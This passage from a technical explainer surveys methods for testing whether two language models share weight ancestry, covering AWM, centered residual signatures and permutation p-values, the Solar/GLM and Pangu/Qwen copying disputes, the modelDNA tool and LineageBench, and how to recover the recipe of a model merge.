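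3. It rearranges the first model's query and key matrices to fit this matching, then compares them with the second model's matrices, layer by layer.
4. It averages the results over all the layers.

The comparison in step 3 uses centered kernel alignment. For each matrix, this method makes a table of how similar every row is to every other row, then measures how well the two tables agree. Rotating all the rows together doesn't change their similarities, so it doesn't change the score.

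The test clearly separated Llama 2 descendants from unrelated models. Sixteen descendants of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models scored between 96.6% and 99.99%, while 16 unrelated models scored 0.81% or less. The unrelated models included Meta's original LLaMA models, which were trained before Llama 2 but share its name and developer.

Zeng and colleagues also compared AWM with older tests on a larger set of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of later change. The table shows the share of related pairs each test detected with a false positive rate of at most 1%, which means no false positives among the 90 unrelated pairs.

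| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Continued pretraining | Pruning | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 50% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| Per-layer spread | 100% | 100% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| HuRef, second version | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 87% |
| AWM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column also includes models extended to handle images or sound, and models expanded by copying parts of a smaller one. Plain cosine's 50% for supervised fine-tuning is surprisingly low given Vicuna's score of 0.999. One possible reason is that a few unrelated pairs scored high, which would raise the threshold for every pair.

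Qwen2.5-Coder was one of the hardest cases because Alibaba had continued training its parent on 5.5 trillion tokens. Its AWM score was 135 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, compared with 0.57 for HuRef. AWM's narrowest success, at 12 standard deviations, was on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had made by pruning a much larger one.

AWM's error rate could be above zero despite its perfect result. Its developers chose the test pairs, and each of the middle columns in the table covers only ten pairs. The 90 unrelated pairs come from 20 models, so they aren't fully independent. Even if they were, a test with no false alarms in 90 pairs could plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 3%. The benchmark also has no separate category for quantized models.

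### Centered residual signatures

The test that Thakur and Khoury published in August 2026 has been tried on quantized models. It uses a part of each layer that expands its input into more dimensions with one matrix, $W_{\text{up}}$, and shrinks it again with another, $W_{\text{down}}$. The model then adds the result back to the original input, which is called a residual connection. For each layer $\ell$, the test multiplies the two matrices:

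$$M_\ell = W_{\text{down}} W_{\text{up}}.$$

In trained models, this product tends to contain a large multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models have this feature in common, so it says nothing about ancestry. A test based on it alone did slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove it, and scale what is left to length 1:

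$$R_\ell = M_\ell - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M_\ell)}{d}\, I, \qquad \phi_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(R_\ell)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(R_\ell)\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the number of rows, and $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the matrix out as one vector. The final score averages the similarity over all $L$ layers:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \phi_\ell^A \cdot \phi_{\pi(\ell)}^B,$$

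where $\pi$ is the pairing of A's layers with B's that gives the highest total similarity. The score can range from −1 to 1, and is near 0 for unrelated models.

A two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose two unrelated models have the products

$$M^A = \begin{pmatrix} -2.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & -1.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^C = \begin{pmatrix} -1.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & -2.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

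Their cosine is 0.99, because both are close to −2 times the identity. After the subtraction, A has (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and C has (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2), and the cosine is exactly 0. The effect is much smaller in real models. The subtraction reduced the average similarity between independently trained small language models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on two sets of small networks, with 52 and 159 pairs, and on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. In all three, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The results for the language models were:

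| Relationship to the reference model | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Low-rank adapter folded in | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled into new weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

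In the larger set of small networks, quantizing weights to as few as 16 levels (4 bits each) had little effect on the score. Pruning lowered the score more, but even with 85% of the weights removed, the lowest score was 0.58, well above the highest score for unrelated networks, 0.20. When the researchers averaged a network with an unrelated one, the score followed the proportions of the merge quite closely.

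They then compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models of the same shape. Vicuna scored 0.996 and Meta's own chat version 0.995. Code Llama scored 0.336, because Meta had trained it much further on code. In the paper's text, all seven unrelated models score below 0.00005, but its table lists one of them, OpenLLaMA, at 0.0004. Code Llama's score is hundreds of times higher than even that.

The method works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. There is little evidence from full-sized models or about false alarms. The language-model benchmark has only eight independently trained models, so many of its unrelated pairs involve the same few models. Two models count as related if their score exceeds every score from a set of comparisons between unrelated models. With seven comparisons, as in the Llama 2 study, the probability of a false alarm could be as high as one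 in eight.

### Exact p-values without retraining

Training thousands of unrelated models for comparison could give a much lower error rate, but it would be far too expensive. Zhu and colleagues found a way to get the same kind of evidence from just the two models being tested.

Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent:

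$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2.$$

These tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models that began from separate random weights count as independent even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

The test makes copies of the first model by shuffling its hidden units and rearranging their connections to match, so each copy computes the same function as the original. If the two models share no weight ancestry, the first model's actual order of units is one of many equally likely orders, so the original should be no more similar to the second model than the copies are. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, their units are in the same order, so the original is more similar to the second model than the shuffled copies are.

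Suppose a layer in one model has three hidden units with weights 1, 3 and 5, and the units in the same positions in the other model have weights 1.1, 2.9 and 5.2. Any of the other five orders would match worse. An unrelated model would have its units in the best order one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the two models descend from the same weights. But a layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, and it is practically impossible for that many to match by chance.

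With $T$ shuffled copies, let $s$ be the similarity between the original models and $s_t$ the similarity when copy $t$ replaces the first model. Leaving aside ties, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s\}}{T+1}.$$

If the models are independent, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any measure of similarity, although a poor measure will miss more related pairs.

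The guarantee depends on two assumptions about how one of the models was made. First, its random starting weights must have had no preferred order of hidden units, as with standard methods. Second, shuffling the units before training must give the same result as shuffling them afterwards. This holds for the usual training algorithms, but would fail if, for example, a developer set each unit's learning rate according to its position. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, needs a slightly more general version of the proof. The other model doesn't have to meet either assumption, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting whoever made it. But the two models must have the same architecture, and the test will probably miss a relationship if someone has rewritten the weights to hide it.

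With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also have a faster method that needs no copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairing preserves their order. For independent models the pairing is a random shuffle, so a standard formula gives the p-value. The results from different layers are independent under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's method combines them:

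$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell \sim \chi^2_{2L}.$$

The researchers applied the tests to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 pairs that shared ancestry. When the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with four of its descendants, including Llemma, the faster method gave p-values of about $10^{-308}$, near the limit of what ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The p-values for four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. In the experiment with two models trained on the same data, four tests at four checkpoints gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93, with one below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

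Earlier researchers got poor results from the plain distance between two models' weights because some related pairs are farther apart than some unrelated ones. The same distance gave the right answers when Zhu and colleagues compared it with the distances for shuffled copies. Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. Code Llama's outputs differ more from Llama 2's than Amber's do, even though Amber is unrelated to Llama 2.

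The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama-2-70B. It showed no relationship between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have the same architecture (p = 0.57).

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models with different architectures or rewritten weights. Llama-style layers have two matrices that feed the same hidden units. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, using the outputs of a different matrix each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its results are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. The test also found every related pair, and it detected Vicuna's relationship to Llama 2 even in layers that the researchers had replaced and retrained from scratch.

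This test can compare single layers, so it can show which parts of a model came from another. Meta has disclosed that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers probably became the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, Meta seems to have kept 8,192 of 14,336 hidden units, chosen from throughout the layer. Tests on individual matrices also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares some weights with Mistral-7B, including the embeddings, although the two models have different architectures. A single score for the whole model could hide such partial ancestry.

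### What a match means for a judge

These tests should work easily on most open judges. Prometheus 2, for instance, was fine-tuned on a few hundred thousand examples, far less training than Llemma or Qwen2.5-Coder had. Reward models usually replace the final output layer with one that produces a single number, but the tests use other parts of the model.

A match shows that two models got at least some of their weights from a common source, but not whether either is the other's parent. KT's Korean safety classifier, for example, would probably match Llama 3.1, Llama Guard 3 and NCSoft's model, but the matches alone would not show how KT had combined the three models.

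A high score is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning took place. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of the Alpaca instruction dataset. The versions trained on 10% and 100% of the data both scored at least 0.998 against the original on AWM, HuRef and the per-layer spread test, and the 100% version scored very slightly higher on AWM and HuRef. Centered residual signatures are more sensitive to heavy training, as Code Llama's 0.336 shows, but we can't tell from a low score whether the extra training used code, Korean text or human preferences.

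The tests therefore can't show whether a judge learned from good labels. If someone fine-tuned one copy of a model on expert verdicts and another on the same verdicts with the winners and losers swapped, both copies would probably match the parent almost perfectly. The tests also can't detect that a judge was distilled from a teacher model. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distilled students scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models.

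A failure to match can be more informative than a match. If a judge's model card lists Llama 3.1 8B as its parent, and the two have the same architecture but a reliable test finds no relationship between them, the card is probably wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning almost never hides the relationship, so the main alternatives are that the test was run incorrectly or that someone deliberately disguised the weights. The conclusion is weaker for a heavily pruned model, or for any pair the test was not designed to compare.

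## Why a similarity score needs a baseline

The score that counts as a match depends on the null baseline, which is the set of scores between models known to be unrelated on the same test. On Thakur and Khoury's test, unrelated language models score about 0.003, so Code Llama's 0.336 is strong evidence that it descends from Llama 2. On a cruder test, two unrelated models can score 0.99, so a score of 0.97 is not evidence of shared ancestry. In January 2026, a Korean AI executive publicly accused a competitor of copying a Chinese model without checking the baseline.

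### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

Upstage, a startup, was one of five teams in a South Korean government competition to develop Korean foundation models. The first evaluation that month would eliminate one team. Entrants had to train their models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry wanted technical evidence of this, such as random starting weights and a complete training record, and any reuse of pretrained weights would disqualify a model. Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on December 30, 2025.

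Two days later, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Ko had used cosine similarity to compare the two models' normalization weights. A normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through a model to a standard size, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko found a similarity of 96.8% "in certain sections".

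Upstage responded the next day with a public verification session, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. The loss started high and fell gradually, as it does when training begins from random weights. A fine-tune of a finished model would normally start with a low loss. Kim also argued that normalization weights have a high cosine similarity between any two language models, and compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents.

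Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim pointed out that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, also appear in GLM's. But a developer can replace a model's vocabulary and keep most of its other weights. Kim also said that normalization weights make up only 0.0004% of Solar, and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. KoreaTechDesk reported that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's, but that figure is just the normalization weights' share of the model. Solar has 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 normalization weights in each, or 393,216 of its 102.6 billion parameters. That share doesn't show whether the remaining weights match.

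Ko deleted the original report and claimed instead that Solar used most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so it had none to copy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. The two models do have similar designs. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the configuration of Solar's experts (parallel subnetworks) stays close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but developers can copy a design without copying any weights.

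On January 3, Ko apologized for publishing the claim before checking it further. *Dopamo's 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that Upstage was still in the competition in August.

### What the revised analysis found

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It compares Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, a real descendant of GLM-4.5-Air made by supervised fine-tuning, and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to Solar or GLM. Sionic AI also calculated the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each model's average weight.

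| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to GLM is no higher than that of Phi, an unrelated model. INTELLECT-3's correlation with GLM is clearly higher than Phi's, while Solar's is about the same as Phi's.

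Accounts of the dispute give several different cosines for Solar and GLM, mostly because they refer to different layers:

- 0.99 is the score of the most similar layer, layer 27.
- 0.95 is the average when each Solar layer is compared with the GLM layer in the same position.
- 0.94 is the average for layers in different positions, such as Solar's layer 10 and GLM's layer 30.
- 0.968 is Ko's original figure. Press reports don't explain how Ko calculated it, but it lies between the average and the maximum, so it may come from a selection of layers.

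The numbers in the revised analysis are not fully consistent either. Its detailed table gives the 47 same-position scores an average of 0.9497 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. A single layer at 0.99 would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.0059, so one of these figures must be wrong. The 0.99 for Phi may also be a best-layer score, which should then be compared with the 0.99 for Solar and GLM. The accusation still fails in both cases, because the unrelated model scores at least as high as Solar.

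The 0.94 for mismatched layers is a useful baseline. If Solar were a fine-tune of GLM, each layer should resemble its GLM counterpart much more than it resembles GLM's other layers. The correlations also barely differ, averaging 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for the rest.

### How unrelated weights reach a cosine of 0.99

Normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. Two sets of them therefore point in roughly the same direction, whatever the models have learned. Suppose one model has the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Their cosine is

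$$\frac{0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99}{0.81 + 1.00 + 1.21} = \frac{2.98}{3.02} \approx 0.99.$$

The first model's weights rise where the second model's fall. Subtracting the average of 1 from each weight leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for the first model and (0.1, 0, −0.1) for the second, so the correlation is −1.

The same thing happens with any number of weights. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the standard deviation of each model's weights divided by their average, and let $r$ be the correlation. If both averages are positive, then

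$$\cos = \frac{1 + r\,c_A c_B}{\sqrt{(1+c_A^2)(1+c_B^2)}}.$$

If two models' normalization weights are uncorrelated, a spread of 10% in both models still gives a cosine of 0.99, and a spread of 23% gives 0.95. The cosine therefore mainly measures how tightly these weights cluster around their average. Thakur and Khoury solve a similar problem by subtracting the identity matrix.

Low correlation alone doesn't prove that Solar is independent. INTELLECT-3 is an easy case because its fine-tuning changed the normalization weights very little. Most values in the first three layers changed, but the average change in the first layer was only about 0.0005, and from layer 13 onward fewer than 10% of values changed at all. Much heavier training could reduce the correlation, and someone trying to hide a copy could alter these weights deliberately. Sionic AI therefore calls the relationship "unclear"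 and recommends testing more of the model with a method such as HuRef.

Upstage's training logs and checkpoints are better evidence of independence. They would be even stronger evidence if an outsider had rerun part of the training from the saved checkpoints, because a company could in principle present logs from a different run.

### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

A similar dispute in 2025 did not end so clearly. On June 30, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which claims that Huawei built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into one with many experts, usually by copying some of its layers, and then continues training.

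The per-layer spread test by Yoon and colleagues gave correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. That average is lower than Ko's 0.968, but it is better evidence of shared ancestry because most other pairs on this test scored only 0.3 to 0.7.

The group also tested the method on models with known parents. The most relevant was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model. Its attention weights still had a similar pattern to its parent's. Pangu's feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer, also resembled those of Qwen2.5-14B.

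The baseline comes from only 12 models and is still too weak to show how often a score like 0.927 would occur by chance. Nine of the 14 models the paper lists for the experiment are from the Qwen family, so the paper offers little evidence about unrelated models from other developers. Pangu's score for the query matrices also falls within the Qwen family's range, which reaches 0.9. Some of those Qwen models may be related by more than their developer, but different sizes are often separate pretraining runs. If separately trained models can reach 0.9, a score of 0.927 is less remarkable than a comparison with 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

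The usual p-value for a correlation can't replace a good baseline here. For two 48-layer models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, even though 0.5 is a typical score for unrelated models on this test. The calculation treats the layers as 48 independent observations, but weights often change gradually with depth, so neighbouring layers tend to be alike. Two unrelated models can also follow the same broad trend from the first layer to the last.

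Huawei denied the claim on July 5. *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the company says it developed the model independently, without continuing the training of anyone else's model. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. Huawei said it had used open-source code and followed the licence requirements, including the copyright notices. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but developers can use the same code to train a model from random weights.

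A former Huawei employee also alleged that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). Alibaba had not commented when zhangxinyue's article appeared, and commenters on Chinese forums doubted that the spread of the weight values was enough to establish copying. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived. In these reports, Huawei responded with a written denial but no training records of the kind Upstage showed.

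The published evidence makes shared ancestry plausible but doesn't establish it. A stronger case would need either Huawei's training records or a test with a known error rate that works on models with different architectures.

### A tool that can decline to answer

Disputes like the one over Pangu prompted Bin Adil and Aamir to build modelDNA, a public tool that compares a model with 37 base models. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, it samples 100 to 300 megabytes of weights, which takes about two minutes. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they designed it to miss some relationships rather than report false ones.

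For each possible ancestor, modelDNA calculates up to four kinds of similarity and combines them into one probability. If it can't calculate one, it uses the average score for unrelated pairs instead. This pulls the result towards "unrelated", although Bin Adil and Aamir say that missing evidence never counts in either direction. The pull is consistent with their aim of avoiding false accusations.

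The tool then gives one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The weights are the same as a reference model's |
| Quantized copy | The weights are the same apart from lower precision |
| Fine-tune | The model is a reference model with further training |
| Same lineage | The model descends from a reference model through heavier training |
| Likely merge | The model matches reference models from two or more families |
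| Same family, unresolved | The evidence suggests a relationship but does not settle it |
| No match | No reference model is similar enough |
| Insufficient | There is too little usable evidence |

A match requires a probability of at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the verdict is "same family, unresolved". The tool also gives this verdict when two models from one family both pass the threshold with probabilities within 0.03 of each other. For example, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1 may match version 0.3 almost equally well. Every report includes the scores of unrelated pairs for comparison. The strongest wording in any report is that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a particular model.

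The probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the pairs rated 0.90 are related. Bin Adil and Aamir calibrated them on artificial models, where the largest error was 0.045. They have too few real examples to check the calibration properly, and advise users to rely on the verdicts and the order of the candidates more than on the exact probabilities.

### LineageBench

Bin Adil and Aamir created LineageBench to test modelDNA on real models. They compared 15 public models with officially documented ancestry against eight possible ancestors. They scored 13 of the models and examined the other two separately as known difficult cases. modelDNA ranked the right ancestor first for all 13 and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

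The lowest probability for a true relationship was 0.943, for Google's gemma-2b-it, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but this unrelated pair did. The tool would therefore report suggestive evidence of a relationship, though not a match, for at least one unrelated pair.

Ranking the right ancestor first is also easier than giving the right verdict. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from merged Mistral fine-tunes, and the tool's verdict was "same family, unresolved". The tool labelled a light fine-tune of Llama 2 a quantized copy because the training had changed the weights so little. A user who relied on that label to check a judge could make the serious mistake of assuming that the judge had no training of its own.

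One of the two difficult cases was SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" and reported that the layer counts differed. Bin Adil and Aamir call this the expected behaviour, but "insufficient" would have been a clearer verdict, because someone who read only "no match" could mistake a descendant for an independent model.

LineageBench also leaves out comparisons between a model and other members of its parent's family, such as a fine-tune of Mistral v0.1 against Mistral v0.3. This is fair for testing whether two models are related, because these are. But the zero false matches don't show how well the tool would detect a judge's model card that names a close relative instead of the real parent.

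### What zero errors in 107 comparisons allows

A test with a small but real error rate could easily get through 107 comparisons without a mistake. If the probability of a false match is $q$ and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^{107}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/107} \approx 0.028.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a false match rate of up to 2.8%. The tool found the right ancestor 13 times out of 13, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 79% for that success rate.

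The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons are not independent. They involve only 21 models, and each appears in several pairs, so one unusual model could affect many results. If the 107 comparisons contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper bound on the false-match rate would be 14%.

Even a low false match rate matters at the scale of Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. At a rate of 1%, comparing each of three million models with one unrelated model would produce about 30,000 false matches. Comparing all three million with one another would involve 4.5 trillion pairs and, if nearly all of them were unrelated, would produce about 45 billion false matches.

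A single modelDNA scan makes up to 37 comparisons. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false match, a model unrelated to all 37 would have a 31% chance of matching at least one. If a judge correctly matched Llama but also falsely matched Gemma, the tool would call it a likely merge of the two families.

Showing that the false match rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. The shuffling tests by Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem for models that share an architecture, because they create a baseline from the two models being compared.

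How far to trust a match also depends on why someone ran the test. Suppose a test finds every real relationship and falsely matches 1% of unrelated pairs. A company uses it to check 10,000 judges against the parents named on their cards, and 500 of the cards name an unrelated model. The test confirms all 9,500 correct cards and about 5 wrong ones, so almost every confirmation is right. Now suppose an investigator uses the same test to look for descendants of one particular model among 10,000 models whose makers say they trained them from scratch, and 100 of them are descendants. The test flags those 100 and about 99 unrelated ones. A match in the second case justifies running a different test or asking for training records, but not making a public accusation.

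The team using the hypothetical judge J is in the first situation, because the card names B and most such claims are probably true. To check the card's claim, the team should also run the test on a known fine-tune of B and on several unrelated models with the same architecture. If J scores close to the fine-tune and far above the unrelated models, then J almost certainly shares ancestry with B.

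## Recovering the parent and the recipe of a merge

If the team's test shows that J almost certainly shares ancestry with B, J could still be B's descendant, ancestor or sibling, and the match gives no information about P or U. To learn more, the team needs evidence about which model came first and a way to split J's weights into contributions from other models.

### Why similarity has no direction

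The cosine between two models' weight vectors is the same in either order, as are the scores from most other tests, so someone who has only a score can only guess which model is the parent. Identifying the parent requires evidence that differs between the two models.

Some modifications leave traces in the weights that can indicate which of two related models is the parent. Quantization rounds weights irreversibly, so if only one model's weights all lie on a coarse grid, that model is probably a quantized copy of the other. Pruning leaves exact zeros, and extending the vocabulary leaves extra rows in the embedding table. *Stemma*, a research prototype by the GitHub user NagaYu, looks for these traces. It correctly identified the parent in all seven test pairs that involved quantization, pruning or added vocabulary. For the other three pairs, which involved supervised fine-tuning, a low-rank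 adapter and continued pretraining, the evidence was close to neutral and the tool gave no answer.

Ten pairs is a very small test, and the reasoning has an exception that matters for judges. To save memory, people often train an adapter on a 4-bit copy of a model and then fold it into the weights at higher precision. The parent then has coarser weights than the child, so the grid rule would mistake the parent for the child.

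Comparing the size of two models' weights is a simpler but less reliable way to tell which model came first. NagaYu compared eight weight matrices from each of two model pairs. Instruction tuning had enlarged the weights in all eight matrices in SmolLM2-135M and shrunk them in all eight in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A third model often helps. Separate rounds of fine-tuning tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so the squared distances roughly add up. If P came from B and J came from P, then

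$$\lVert\theta_J-\theta_B\rVert^2 \approx \lVert\theta_P-\theta_B\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta_J-\theta_P\rVert^2,$$

and the longest of the three distances is the one between B and J. If P and J are separate fine-tunes of B, the longest distance is between P and J. In both cases, the model left out of the longest distance is the one in the middle. The distances would be the same if the whole chain ran backwards, from J to P to B, so the team still has to know that B came first. For a famous base model, the release date usually settles that.

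### Family trees from weights

Horwitz and colleagues have extended this reasoning to whole collections of models. The method in their 2024 paper, Model Tree Heritage Recovery, works roughly as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every two models and groups close ones into families.
2. It estimates direction from the outliers among each model's weights, using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values lie far from the rest. Outliers tend to become more prominent during pretraining and less so during fine-tuning.
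3. It picks the directed tree with the lowest total cost. A link costs more if the two models are far apart or if the outliers suggest the opposite direction.

Their later atlas of Hugging Face models adds some patterns in how people publish models. For example, quantized copies rarely have children, and people usually upload a parent before its descendants.

The 2024 method reconstructed families whose structure was already known, including versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. However, few families have a known structure. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the atlas team had to inspect its largest families by hand to fill in missing parents. Accuracy on well-documented families may also be a poor predictor of accuracy on undocumented ones, especially those that contain merges.

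Merges are the main weakness of these trees. A merge has several parents, and its distances to other models can also put it in the wrong place. In the two-weight example, the base is (1.00, 1.00), A is (1.10, 1.00), B (here the second fine-tune, not the base model of the hypothetical judge) is (1.00, 1.20), and the merge of 60% A and 40% B is (1.06, 1.08). B is 0.20 from the base but only 0.13 from the merge, so the shortest tree that connects all four models attaches B to the merge, as if B had been fine-tuned from it.

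NagaYu measured a similar effect in real weights, using a merge of 60% of one fine-tune and 40% of a model made by continued pretraining. The merge was 0.00068 from their common base, while its parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away, because averaging had partly cancelled their changes. A method that assumes models move steadily away from the base would place this merge before both of its parents. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, both papers by Horwitz and colleagues list undocumented merges as an unsolved problem.

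### Solving for the proportions

The problem becomes much easier if someone already has a list of possible parents. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared base and $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$ the task vector of candidate $k$. Subtracting the base from the merge leaves a weighted sum of task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} - \theta_0 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \tau_k.$$

In the example, the left side is (0.06, 0.08), A's task vector is (0.10, 0) and B's is (0, 0.20). This gives two equations:

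$$0.06 = 0.10\,\lambda_A, \qquad 0.08 = 0.20\,\lambda_B.$$

The solution is $\lambda_A = 0.6$ and $\lambda_B = 0.4$. The shares add up to 1, so nothing is left over for the base.

With two weights and two candidates, some combination of A and B fits any point, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is a merge. A real model provides billions of equations for a handful of unknowns, and they will not all agree unless the recipe is roughly right. The usual approach is least squares, which chooses the shares that minimize the total squared error. The remaining error then shows how well the proposed parents explain the model.

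Subtracting the base is essential. Fine-tunes of one base usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with each other, because most of each weight vector is the base itself. With the raw weights, a fit can barely distinguish the candidates, and small errors change the estimated shares greatly. After subtraction, the task vectors of separate training runs are usually close to perpendicular, so their shares are easy to separate. In their tool modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir get the same effect by requiring all the shares, including the base's, to add up to 1.

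They also avoid downloading the full models. For a given type and size of matrix in a given layer, modelDNA reads the same positions in every model. A merge that is 60% A and 40% B everywhere has the same proportions at the sampled positions, and about half a million positions are enough for a fit.

The equation is exact for weighted averages and task arithmetic, apart from rounding, and nearly exact for SLERP when the parents are close together. TIES and DARE fit it less well because they delete some of the changes. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the deletions to increase the leftover error without distorting the estimated shares. That seems reasonable for DARE, which deletes changes at random, but less so for TIES, which does not. Results from *Stemma* support this distinction, though they cover only four merges. The average error in the shares was 0.0004 for one DARE merge and 0.027 for one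 SLERP merge, but 0.126 for two TIES merges, where the tool also missed some of the parents.

Decomposition could fill gaps in some judges' model cards. KT built its Korean safety classifier by adding Llama Guard 3's task vector to NCSoft's model, but listed only a Llama 3.1 base. Someone who suspected this merge could fit the classifier's weights using both models' task vectors. Before KT's final fine-tuning, both models' shares should have been close to 1 in most of the weights, and the base's share close to −1. The negative share would be correct, because KT had subtracted Llama 3.1. The final fine-tuning would add some error to the fit.

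### When more than one recipe fits

Suppose someone averages the base equally with a model C, whose weights are (1.12, 1.16). The result is

$$0.5 \times (1.00, 1.00) + 0.5 \times (1.12, 1.16) = (1.06, 1.08),$$

which is exactly the merge of A and B. Nothing in the merged weights favours one recipe over the other.

More dimensions do not remove this ambiguity. For any share $s$ between 0 and 1, a single parent at

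$$\theta_0 + \frac{\theta_{\text{merge}}-\theta_0}{s}$$

gives the same merge when someone mixes it with the base at share $s$. C is the case where $s = 0.5$. A merge with billions of weights therefore still has infinitely many possible recipes, as long as the parents can be any points at all.

In high dimensions, an existing model that was trained separately is extremely unlikely to be at one of those points by chance. If a mixture of two published models reproduces billions of weights almost perfectly, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The ambiguity still matters if someone could have made the alternative parent, for example by merging the same ingredients in other proportions. C's task vector, (0.12, 0.16), is 1.2 times A's plus 0.8 times B's, so if A, B and C are all candidates, the shares have no unique solution, however many weights the models have.

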